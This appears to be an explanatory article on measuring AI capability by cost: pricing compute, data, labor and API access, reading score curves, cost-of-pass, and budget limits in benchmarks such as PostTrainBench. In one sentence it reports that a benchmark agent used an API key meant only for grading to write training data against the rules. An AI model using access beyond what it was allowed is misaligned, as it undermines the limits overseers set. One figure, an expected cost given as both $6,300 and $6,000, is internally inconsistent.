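# Stating AI capability as what can be achieved for a given sum of money

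## What it means to state an AI capability at a price

To state an AI capability at a price is to say what a system can achieve when someone spends a given sum of money on it. Most AI evaluations produce a single result, such as the share of problems a system solves. When a language model gives one short answer per question, every answer costs about the same, and evaluators lose little by ignoring the cost. But many current systems work as agents. They run for hours, write and test programs, abandon failed attempts and start again, and every step costs money.

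Saying that a model can or cannot do X is incomplete, because the result may depend on how long the model runs, how often it retries, and whether its user is allowed to buy data, hire people or train another model.

A model that fails a task on a fixed budget may still be able to do it, as a mathematics test from September 2026 shows. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August of that year. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other models solved none, and every failed attempt ended because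 the budget ran out. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various setups, and Astra solved three more problems. Every solution to those three cost at least $363, which was more than the first test allowed.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare a test with a tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI an older distinction from philosophy and psychology between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. A failure to perform does not prove a lack of competence, so a test score is evidence from which an evaluator infers a capability. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that this inference already assumes some theory of what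 being capable means. The budget is one of the assumptions, and it is easy to write down.

### The four things money buys

Spending on an AI system goes to four kinds of input: compute, data, labor and access.

Compute is the work done by computer chips. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Cloud companies rent out GPUs, and a GPU hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Many users instead pay a developer to run the model for them. Their software sends requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API), and each request is an API call. The developer usually charges for each token, roughly a short word or part of one, that the model reads or writes. The programmer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the same as Anthropic's Claude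 Fable 5.1. At those prices, an attempt in which the model reads four million tokens and writes one million costs $90.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone can download, run or modify the model. Users pay for GPU hours rather than paying the developer a fee per token. They can spend that compute on training the model further as well as on inference, which means running a trained model. In its analysis of a 2025 contest on visual puzzles, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, described a method that trains a very small network to represent the program that solves a puzzle. People who use this method spend money on training instead of on running a large model.

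Data is the material a system learns from or consults. Epoch AI gave its agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, according to its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Free material like this adds little to the cost, but a dataset that experts must write from scratch can add a lot.

Labor is human work, such as labeling examples, checking answers, or doing something physical that software cannot do. AI agents can already hire people on a small scale. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a website, Rentahuman.ai, where agents find people through an API and pay them in stablecoins, digital currencies tied to an ordinary one. The article describes the site as probably a gimmick. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job advertisements on it, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons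 in Washington. These advertisements give prices for the work, but they do not prove that much of it gets done.

Access is the use of something that another party controls, such as a stronger model, a search engine or a laboratory instrument. *InfoAgent* (2026), a paper on a system that makes infographics, includes charges for online search in its cost per request, although search adds nothing to its token count.

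### Why dollars

A person with $1,000 to spend on a task could buy 20 million written tokens from GPT-6 Astra, 33 hours of work at the pigeon counter's rate, or some of each. Tokens and hours are too different for a count of either to rank one mixture against another, but the mixtures can be ranked by price because everything in them is for sale and the buyer has to choose.

The economics of this is old. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, take it from Michael Farrell's 1957 theory of productive efficiency. If a producer uses quantities x₁, x₂ and so on of several inputs, at prices w₁, w₂ and so on, the total cost is

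C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Farrell called a producer technically efficient if it could not cut any input without losing output, and price efficient if it used the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. A developer that wastes no tokens could still be overspending if a hired expert would do part of the job for less, and it would need to compare prices to find out.

Evaluators sometimes set budgets in other units. For a different set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) allows each model a million output tokens per try and four tries per problem. This rule is simple and does not change when providers change their prices, but it treats a token from a cheap model and a token from an expensive one as equal. *InclusionMed* (2026), a study of AI in healthcare, reports two models with similar overall scores whose average inference cost per task differed about 24-fold. Dollars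 also allow AI to be compared with human work, which is why ARC Prize (2025) chose cost as its first measure of efficiency. Dollar budgets have limits, since some inputs are not available to every buyer and some delays cannot be shortened by spending more.

### The score curve and two ways to read it

Once spending has a unit, a system's ability on a task can be described by a curve showing its score at each level of spending. Tom Cunningham set out the possible measures in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note for METR, which tests AI agents. He writes s(x) for the score a system reaches when someone spends x. The score can be the speed of an optimized program, the share of a set of tasks solved, or the probability of solving one task.

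There are two basic ways to read such a curve. Score at fixed spend is the score s(x) that a system reaches on a chosen budget x, which is the same for every system being compared. Cost at fixed score is the smallest x for which s(x) ≥ s*, where s* is the chosen target score. If no amount of spending reaches the target, that cost has no finite value.

The numbers below are invented. They give the share of tasks that two systems solve at three budgets per task.

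| Budget per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 10% |
| $100 | 45% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 80% |

System A is far ahead at $10, but System B is far ahead at $1,000, so which system is more capable depends on the budget. The table also gives a split result when we compare the cost of reaching a given score. Among the budgets tried, A reaches 40% for $10 while B needs $100, but only B reaches 80%, for $1,000. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, holds that a claim to have beaten a rival can be verified only if it compares scores at the same cost or costs at the same score. A higher score at a higher, undisclosed cost could come from a better method or simply from more spending.

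Cunningham's note derives three more measures from a system's own curve. The first is the score at the plateau, where further spending adds little. This suits System A but has no definite value for a system whose curve keeps rising. The second is the return to spending, which is how steeply the score climbs. On some tasks the score rises by a constant amount each time the budget doubles, and on others it follows a power law, in which each 1% of extra spending raises the score by a constant percentage. The third is an expenditure-adjusted score, which subtracts the cost from the value of the result and so requires a judgment about that value. Five more measures compare the system's curve with a human one, including the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Cunningham mostly declines to say which measure is best. His rule of thumb is that the plain score is enough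 when the curve flattens at a reasonable budget, and that evaluators otherwise need to account for spending.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds the rule that if the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is a lower bound on what the system can do. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes that evaluators publish performance against compute instead of single numbers, and that developers' safety frameworks account for heavy but realistic spending.

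The curve can depend on how the budget is applied. A person with a week to work plans differently from one with a day, and the same may be true of an agent, so stopping a long run early can give a different score from a run planned to be short. Cunningham recommends telling the agent its budget, and Epoch AI's agents have a tool that reports how much is left. The score can also depend on whether $100 is a cap on every task or an average that lets the agent spend less on easy tasks and more on hard ones.

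A curve also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles for $26,000 with a standard harness, and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. So "GPT-6 Astra at $20,000" doesn't identify a score unless the harness is also specified.

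### Price, cost and value

A dollar figure attached to an AI result can mean the price the buyer paid, the provider's cost of supplying the service, or the value of the output.

Most published figures are prices, because outsiders can look prices up. The provider's cost for chips, electricity and staff may be well below the price or, when a company sells at a loss to win customers, above it. A developer that runs its own model pays only that cost, so $10,000 may buy more use of the model inside the company than outside it. Human work has the same gap between price and cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that a person would solve one of its puzzles for about $5 while using a few cents' worth of energy.

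The stated price often covers only part of the cost. *InclusionMed* computes its costs from token use and published prices. On four public benchmarks, it leaves out failed runs and retries, as well as charges for search, tools and grading.

The price of a result does not measure its value. Astra's disproof of one Erdős problem cost $218, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, picked only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The value of a result to the buyer can change which purchase is best, even when the systems and their prices stay the same. In the invented table, if each percentage point is worth $10 to the buyer, the best purchase is System A at $10 per task, for a net gain of $390. If each point is worth $50, the best purchase is System B at $1,000, for a net gain of $3,000.

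### Saying what a system cannot do

Safety decisions often rest on a claim that a system is unable to do something dangerous. With a budget in it, such an inability claim has this form:

> System S cannot do X for less than $B, at prices of date D, with probability above p.

S has to include the harness and any tools, as the two ARC-AGI-3 results show. X has to be specific enough for a judge to tell success from failure, which is true of a Lean proof of a stated theorem but not of "help with a cyberattack".

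B is the spending limit, and it determines what kind of person or organization the claim is about. McFadyen and colleagues observe that the high end of the curve is informative about well-resourced actors, and the low end about misuse by people with little money. The claim also needs to list what B covers. A limit of $300 on tokens is much looser than a limit of $300 on everything, since a user limited only on tokens might also buy a dataset or a week of an expert's time.

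D is included because the same work has different prices at different times. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, before o3 had a public price. In March 2025 it listed the cost of the run that scored 75.7% as $200 per task, using the prices of a related model. It later changed the figure for the same run to $26, using the prices of another. If a model has no published price at the time of the test, Epoch AI recalculates the cost of every attempt once the price is known, and counts a solution only if it cost at most $300 at that price. *InfoAgent* archives the price list it used.

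The claim needs a probability p because these systems work partly by chance. Without p, one lucky success in a million tries would make the claim false. p must be the probability of success for the whole budget, not for a single attempt. If an attempt costs $300 and succeeds 3% of the time, $3,000 buys ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

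Evidence for a claim of this kind is hard to collect. Astra solved Erdős problem 1 in two of four attempts, at $405 and $1,384, so no attempt produced a proof for less than $300. That fits the claim that Astra cannot solve the problem with probability above one half for less than $300, but it hardly establishes it. Even if the chance of success below $300 were one half, four attempts in a row would fail to achieve it one time in sixteen. The attempts also covered only the setups that Epoch AI tried, whereas the claim covers every way of spending the money.

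Still, stating a budget makes a claim much less likely to become false. The September test left most of the list unsolved, and a natural summary would have been that AI cannot solve those problems. That was wrong within two months. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. It is still true that five named models, in one harness, had solved two of the 68 at $300 per attempt.

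## Converting compute, data, labor and access into dollars

A project's total cost in dollars depends on which hours, tokens and people the evaluator counts, and on whose prices apply. These choices can easily double the figure for compute, and can change the figure for training data from nothing to billions of dollars.

### Compute

Someone who rents chips pays

rental cost = price per GPU hour × number of GPUs × hours

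MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used 512 GPUs for three weeks, or 258,048 GPU hours, on one stage of training its M1 model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost of that stage as $0.53 million, or about $2.05 per GPU hour.

Prices vary between providers. For an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, *InferenceBench* (2026) uses $1.99, a price published by the cloud company Runpod. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) assumes $2.50 to $3. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that run experiments on training language models, uses $3.49, the median price across 41 cloud providers for a GPU of the class its agents used.

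The cost of compute also depends on which hours are counted. The agents in *Athanor* had 3,315 GPU hours available over four days, and their jobs occupied the GPUs for 3,086 of them. *Athanor* prices only the occupied hours, at about $10,800. Pricing all the available hours would add about $800. A renter pays for occupied hours even when the GPUs do little work. For 155 of these hours, GPUs ran at less than a tenth of their capacity while they waited for the longest output in a batch, and jobs took about 90 more hours to start up.

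A company that owns its chips has a different cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge a training run for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it. They assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, which works out at about 28% a year. If a chip costs P to acquire and training starts t years after the chip came on the market, its value at the start is

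V = P / 10^(0.14t)

and the run costs approximately

V × (chip hours / 8,760) × 0.322

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. P includes the chip's share of the server and the network, which roughly doubles the price of the chip alone.

A hypothetical GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Each hour of training costs $1.47 if training starts when the GPU is released, or $1.07 if it starts a year later. The formula counts only the hours a project uses, so an owner whose chips are idle half the time actually pays twice the formula's figure per useful hour.

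The owner also pays for electricity:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × chip's maximum power × average share of that power drawn × data center overhead × chip hours

Energy for the hypothetical GPU costs about 5 cents an hour if the GPU averages 75% of its 0.7-kilowatt maximum draw, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other overhead add 20%.

Cottier and colleagues applied both methods to the largest training runs and found that costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. They think the rental figures are too high for leading developers, which usually own their hardware or have private agreements with cloud companies. Their estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, show how much a cost figure depends on what it includes.

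| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware and energy for the final training run | $40 million |
| Hardware for all development, including experiments | $90 million |
| Buying the training hardware outright | $800 million |

An evaluator asking what an outsider could do with $10,000 should use rental prices, because nobody can buy a small fraction of a computing cluster for a week. The hourly cost of ownership suits questions about a developer that already has the chips. The purchase price suits questions about whether a new company could enter the field.

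The GPT-4 figures in the table exclude staff costs. To estimate these, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the number of contributors by the share of their time spent on the model, the length of the project and their annual pay. Their median estimate of annual pay, including taxes and benefits, was $330,000, and for most models they assumed a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the project. On those assumptions, staff costs for a year-long project with 100 contributors would be $6.6 million.

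Cottier and colleagues broke down the total development cost of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and development staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. If employee equity is excluded, staff made up between about a fifth and a third. These percentages are rough because few companies publish how their employees divide their time. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff percentage, and the researchers suspect that they overestimated the work done by its 941 listed contributors.

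### Access

The most common kind of access is paid use of another company's model. Besides the prices for tokens read (input) and written (output), many providers offer a lower price for cached tokens, which are input that the provider has recently processed and stored. The cost is

(input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

with prices usually given per million tokens.

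Caching can greatly reduce the cost of running an agent. A model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the agent's software sends the whole history of the task each time. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, averaging 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. At GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the input costs $50 and the output $5. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, at an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the input costs $9.50 and the total falls from $55 to $14.50. The total number of tokens is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't calculate the cost from that number alone.

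Prices also vary widely between models. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* reports $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and warns that the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task. Cost also depends on the payment plan. Monthly subscriptions used to be much cheaper than paying per token for heavy users, but agents use so many tokens that providers are moving away from flat rates. GitHub began switching its Copilot coding assistant to usage-based pricing in June 2026. Evaluators who want others to be able to repeat their calculations should use the public price per token, even if some users pay less.

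When users run an open-weight model themselves, the cost of using it falls under compute. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mistakes, lists total API charges of $16,493, with no API charge for the models its authors ran themselves. Each of those models occupied eight GPUs while working on a single task, which comes to $16 an hour at an assumed $2 per GPU hour.

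Whether access or compute is the larger expense depends on the project. In *Athanor*, agents spent four days training models, and the agents' own tokens made up 9% of the roughly $11,800 total. In *InferenceBench*, which tests whether agents can make a language model run faster, twelve two-hour runs use $47.76 of GPU time, but the total cost ranges from about $70 to $1,650, depending mainly on which model the agent uses.

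### Data

A buyer who licenses an existing dataset pays the price that the owner asks. A buyer who needs new data pays to produce it:

production cost = number of items × hours per item × hourly wage + cost of checking

A third option is to have a model write the data, which turns the cost of data into a cost of tokens.

Much of the data used to train language models had no price at all, because developers collected it from the public internet. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, asked what it would have cost to pay people to write it. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, which is a slow typing speed but leaves no time for thought, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This gives

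cost = words / (30 × 60) × $3.85

or about $2.14 per thousand words. A novel of 70,000 words costs $150.

Kandpal and Raffel applied the formula to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times. In the text, they put GPT-4 at 300 times, but DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 6,000 times. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If every token counts as a word, the formula gives a data cost of about $32 billion, roughly 5,700 times the reported training cost of $5.6 million.

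The assumptions are deliberately low. By this method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. However, the method counts words without regard to quality, and a developer who had to pay for every word would surely buy fewer of them.

Kandpal and Raffel set out to argue that writers deserve compensation. Someone who wants to know what a system can achieve for $10,000 instead needs to know what the spender would have to pay for the data. That is close to zero for text anyone can download, the licence fee for a private collection, and the production cost for data that doesn't exist yet.

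### Labor

The cost of labor is hours multiplied by the hourly wage, plus any taxes, benefits or fees the employer pays. Cottier and colleagues added 25% to 40% to base salaries for taxes and benefits.

The wage depends on what the work requires and where the worker lives. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of $1 to $50 an hour for people who label data. The typical pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI research staff comes to about $165 an hour for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. At these rates, forty hours of work would cost $40 to $2,000 for data labeling and about $6,600 for AI research.

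| Worker | Hourly cost | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeler, lowest estimate | $1 | $40 |
| Worker on the median minimum wage | $3.85 | $154 |
| Data labeler, highest estimate | $50 | $2,000 |
| AI research staff | $165 | $6,600 |

A worker with a lower wage can cost more per completed task. A person without the right training may take longer or make mistakes that someone else has to correct, and may not be able to do some tasks, such as checking a proof, at all. Employers also often pay several people to label the same item so they can compare the answers.

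Some studies pay annotators by the task instead of by the hour. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* paid ten annotators $100 each for every group of examples they labeled, or $1,000 per group. That total is enough to price a project, but an evaluator would also need to know how long the labeling took to work out what the same labels would cost in another country.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to build a specialized model, for example one that sorts legal documents by type. It downloads an open-weight model for free, buys a dataset, hires people to label additional examples and trains the model on rented GPUs. The project and its prices are invented.

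| Input | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 200 GPU hours | $2.50 per hour | $500 |
| Access | 40 million tokens | $10 per million | $400 |
| Data | One dataset | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Labor | 40 hours of annotation | $30 per hour | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | | **$3,600** |

The tokens are those the agent itself uses to plan the work and write the programs, and $10 is an average over all the tokens it reads and writes.

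The dataset and labels cost $2,700 together. This is a setup cost, because the agent can use them again if its first model is poor. The GPU time and tokens cost $900 per attempt, so a second attempt would add $900 rather than $3,600.

Whether an item is a setup cost or a cost per attempt depends on how the project uses it. If the people graded the finished model's answers instead of labeling examples in advance, they would have to repeat the work for every new model. The setup cost would then be $1,500 and the cost per attempt $2,100, although the total for one attempt would still be $3,600.

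The project's total cost depends much more on the annotators' wage than on the GPU price. At the GPU prices quoted earlier, from $1.99 to $3.49 an hour, the total ranges from $3,498 to $3,798. If the annotators are instead paid the lowest or highest rate in the labor table, it ranges from $2,440 to $9,000. For this project, an evaluator would do better to find out who can label legal documents, and for how much, than to look for a more exact GPU price.

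### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a well-known example of this kind of calculation, splits the model's cost into three parts, all for computing on the H800, another Nvidia GPU.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
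| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training turns the result into a useful assistant.

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 GPUs, so the $2 is an assumed rental price, not what the company paid. The total also leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", according to the report. An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes.

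The number of hours seems about right. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict the cost of training a model of this size and arrived at a similar figure, about 2.5 million GPU hours. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million, a little over half the cost in the first calculation, because it assumed a price of about $1.16 per hour.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole development project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. If DeepSeek was typical, its total computing, including the excluded experiments, would have cost between about $6.7 million and $22 million at the same rental price, before salaries. This range is rough because the estimate rests on evidence from other organizations, and DeepSeek may have been unusually economical.

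The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run at rental prices, for someone who already knew exactly how to do it. A company starting from nothing would need much more. People often compare the figure with others that may cover more work. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with an estimate of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that V3 was much more cost-efficient. V3 may well have been cheaper, but the figures show by how much only if they cover the same work. Including experiments as well as the final run more than doubled Cottier and colleagues' hardware estimate for GPT-4.

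Researchers still leave out spending on discarded development runs in much smaller projects. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) prices two ways of training an agent at $84 and $184, using $2 per GPU hour, and excludes such runs.

### What the limits of PostTrainBench are worth

Many tests of AI agents limit hardware and time without setting a budget in dollars. One of them, PostTrainBench, measures whether an agent can post-train a small language model without help. Rank and colleagues give the agent one of four open-weight models that have only been pre-trained, and one of seven benchmarks to improve it on. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice. The agent can search the internet and choose its own data and methods, but it can't train on the test questions or submit a different model. It has ten hours on one H100 GPU. *RSI-Prime* (2026) confirms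 that version 1.2 of the benchmark keeps this limit and times the final scoring separately.

At $2.50 to $3 an hour, ten hours of GPU time cost $25 to $30. Together, all 28 combinations of model and benchmark cost up to $840. Many agents use less than their limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, usually stopped within two or three hours, which would cost $5 to $9.

In the original results, from March 2026, the best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, achieved an average score of 23.2%. The models scored 7.5% before any post-training and 51.1% when their developers post-trained them. Agents sometimes did better than the developers on a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, Google had trained its version for many tasks, while the agent trained Gemma only for this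 test.

Newer agents have come closer to the developers' scores. In the November paper *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. This result is not directly comparable with the March averages, which covered all four models.

It would be wrong to say that these agents can post-train a model for $30, because the limit leaves several inputs unpriced:

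- **The agent's own tokens.** Rank and colleagues report API costs of about $600 to $750 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than $35 for GPT-5.2. A run here seems to mean all 28 combinations, since they also describe a single nine-hour attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 that cost $4.62.
- **The starting model.** The agent receives it for free, although its developer paid to train it.
- **Data.** The agent can use any dataset it finds online. The people who wrote and labeled the data did their work before the ten hours began.
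- **The agent's preparation.** The authors of *RSI-Prime* gave an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, extra training in how to train other models, and then tested it on the benchmark. The limit doesn't cover the cost of that training.
- **Other models.** Some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the agent has a key to OpenAI's API. The rules forbid using it for anything else, but one agent used it to write training examples.
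- **Final scoring and checks for cheating.** These take place after the agent has finished.

Token costs alone can change a comparison between agents. If a run means all 28 combinations, Claude Opus 4.6 used $21 to $27 of tokens per combination and GPT-5.2 used at most $1.25. A full ten hours of GPU time brings the totals to about $46 to $57 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $26 to $31 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 cost nearly twice as much on equal hardware.

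The rules also prevent the agent from making some useful purchases, such as hiring an annotator or buying a private dataset, that a person with the same money could make. Unpriced inputs make the true cost of a result higher than $30, but someone free to spend the full $30 as they liked might get a better result.

Other benchmarks of this kind set different limits. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), which covers models that handle images, sound and video, allows eight GPUs for up to 24 hours. That is 192 GPU hours, or $480 at $2.50 an hour. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) gives its agents up to 20 hours on one GPU, including time spent generating data, but sets no dollar limit on the tokens they use.

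A benchmark can also limit access in dollars. *Video2World* (2026), in which agents write programs that simulate scenes from videos, limits each attempt to three hours and $60 in API charges. Even the most expensive models used only about $14 per attempt. *RSI Arena* (2026), in which agents train language models that people then rate, provides 1,000 GPU hours and a separate amount of API credit. Both inputs have a price, but an agent can't exchange one for the other. GPT-6 Astra spent $288, nearly all of its API credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 of its GPU hours, leaving about $2,450 worth unused at $2.50 an hour.

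## Cost per attempt, per task and per success

The $3,600 for the document-sorting project covers one attempt, which may not produce a model good enough to use. Someone who needs a working model has to keep paying for attempts until one succeeds, so the extra cost depends on the chance of success.

### Deriving the cost per success

Suppose an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R. The buyer always makes the first attempt, makes a second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − R, makes a third with probability (1 − R)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

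1 + (1 − R) + (1 − R)² + … = 1/R

so the expected cost of one success is

cost per success = C/R

Erol and colleagues define the cost-of-pass as the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time, a success costs $10 on average. If an attempt costs $1 but succeeds only 5% of the time, a success costs $20. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite. It falls if tokens get cheaper, if the model uses fewer of them, or if it succeeds more often.

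The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. It also assumes that the buyer can recognize a success, and so knows when to stop, and can afford to keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

The assumption of a fixed success rate usually fails when results are averaged over many problems. Suppose a model always solves 50 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 50. Its average success rate of 50% suggests a cost of 2C per success, but the true cost is C for the half it solves and infinite for the rest. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, consider the reasoning behind cost-of-pass flawed because retrying the same question does not reliably produce a correct answer.

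The objection is right about benchmark averages, but Erol and colleagues largely avoid it by defining R separately for each problem. A practical difficulty remains, because they estimated R from only eight attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight attempts, which would make the estimated cost infinite although the true cost is 20C.

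Being able to recognize success matters most on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its cost per success is only four times the tiny cost of a guess. Erol and colleagues had a small model answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at random. The cost came to $0.00021 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine result. The guesses would be useless to a buyer without the answer key. The researchers suggest excluding guessers from comparisons, or counting a success only if the model gives the same answer when the options are reordered.

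### The cheapest option for each problem

A buyer can choose between models or pay a person instead. Erol and colleagues define the frontier cost-of-pass of a problem as the lowest cost per success among all available models and a human expert, who they assume is always right. Including the expert keeps this cost finite when no model can solve the problem. They then average the cost over all problems in a dataset.

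Their results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, show why it matters to choose problem by problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was right in 37% of attempts at $0.00015 each. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was right in 94% of attempts at about $0.01 each. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate makes the small model look more than 20 times cheaper per success. But the small model failed every attempt at roughly three problems in ten. If the buyer pays an expert whenever that is the cheaper way to get a correct answer, the average cost per problem is $3.38 with the small model and $0.21 with DeepSeek-R1, almost all of it for the expert.

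Across six datasets, small models were cheapest for simple arithmetic, large models did well on questions that require knowledge, and reasoning models were cheapest for hard mathematics despite their higher prices. The frontier cost of hard mathematics fell quickly between May 2024 and February 2025. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve that declines toward a floor, and the part of the cost above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024 problems. Those rates come from ten models over nine months.

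The researchers also tested ways to use the same model more effectively. In majority voting, a model answers several times and the most common answer is used. This produced no saving on any of the six datasets. Three votes cost three times as much as one, so voting lowers the cost per success only if it more than triples the success rate, which is impossible when a single answer is right more than a third of the time. A method called TALE-EP, in which the model first estimates how many tokens it needs, cut the frontier cost by 67% on primary-school word problems but by only 0.2% on MATH-500.

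### Expected cost and the chance of success

Suppose one attempt in four at the document-sorting project produces a good enough model. Dividing $3,600 by 0.25 gives $14,400 per success. That would be correct if every attempt required a new dataset and new labels. But $2,700 of the $3,600 is a setup cost, and each further attempt adds only $900. The expected cost is

setup cost + (cost per attempt / R) = $2,700 + (4 × $900) = $6,300

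The expected cost of $6,000 is an average over lucky and unlucky buyers. Many succeed for less, so someone with less than $6,000 may still be able to do the project. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ.

| Budget | Attempts it pays for | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | 1 | 25% |
| $4,500 | 2 | 44% |
| $5,400 | 3 | 58% |
| $6,300 | 4 | 68% |
| $9,900 | 8 | 90% |
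| $12,600 | 11 | 96% |

A buyer with $5,400 is more likely than not to succeed, although the expected cost is $6,300. A buyer who wants a 95% chance needs 11 attempts and $12,600, twice the expected cost.

The budget in an inability claim depends on the probability that the claim states. This system cannot do the project for less than $4,500 with a probability above 25%, because a budget below $4,500 buys at most one attempt, which has a 25% chance of success. For a claim with a 5% threshold, the budget must be below $3,600, because $3,600 is enough for one attempt.

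The number of people who might try also matters. If ten people each spend $3,600 and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. A low probability of success for each person is not very reassuring when a single success would do serious harm.

Two systems can have the same cost per success and still suit different budgets. Suppose one system's attempts cost $10 each and succeed 1% of the time, while another's cost $500 each and succeed half the time. Both have a cost per success of $1,000. With $100, a buyer has about a 10% chance of success using the cheap attempts and no chance using the expensive ones. With $1,000, the chances are 63% and 75%. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this variation.

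These probabilities assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when they reuse the same setup. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dataset is too poor to train a useful model, and that each attempt succeeds half the time if the dataset is good. The first attempt still has a 25% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 47%, rather than the 68% it would be if they were independent, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. A buyer who keeps failing should at some point stop paying for GPU time and buy a different dataset.

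### How much to spend on each attempt

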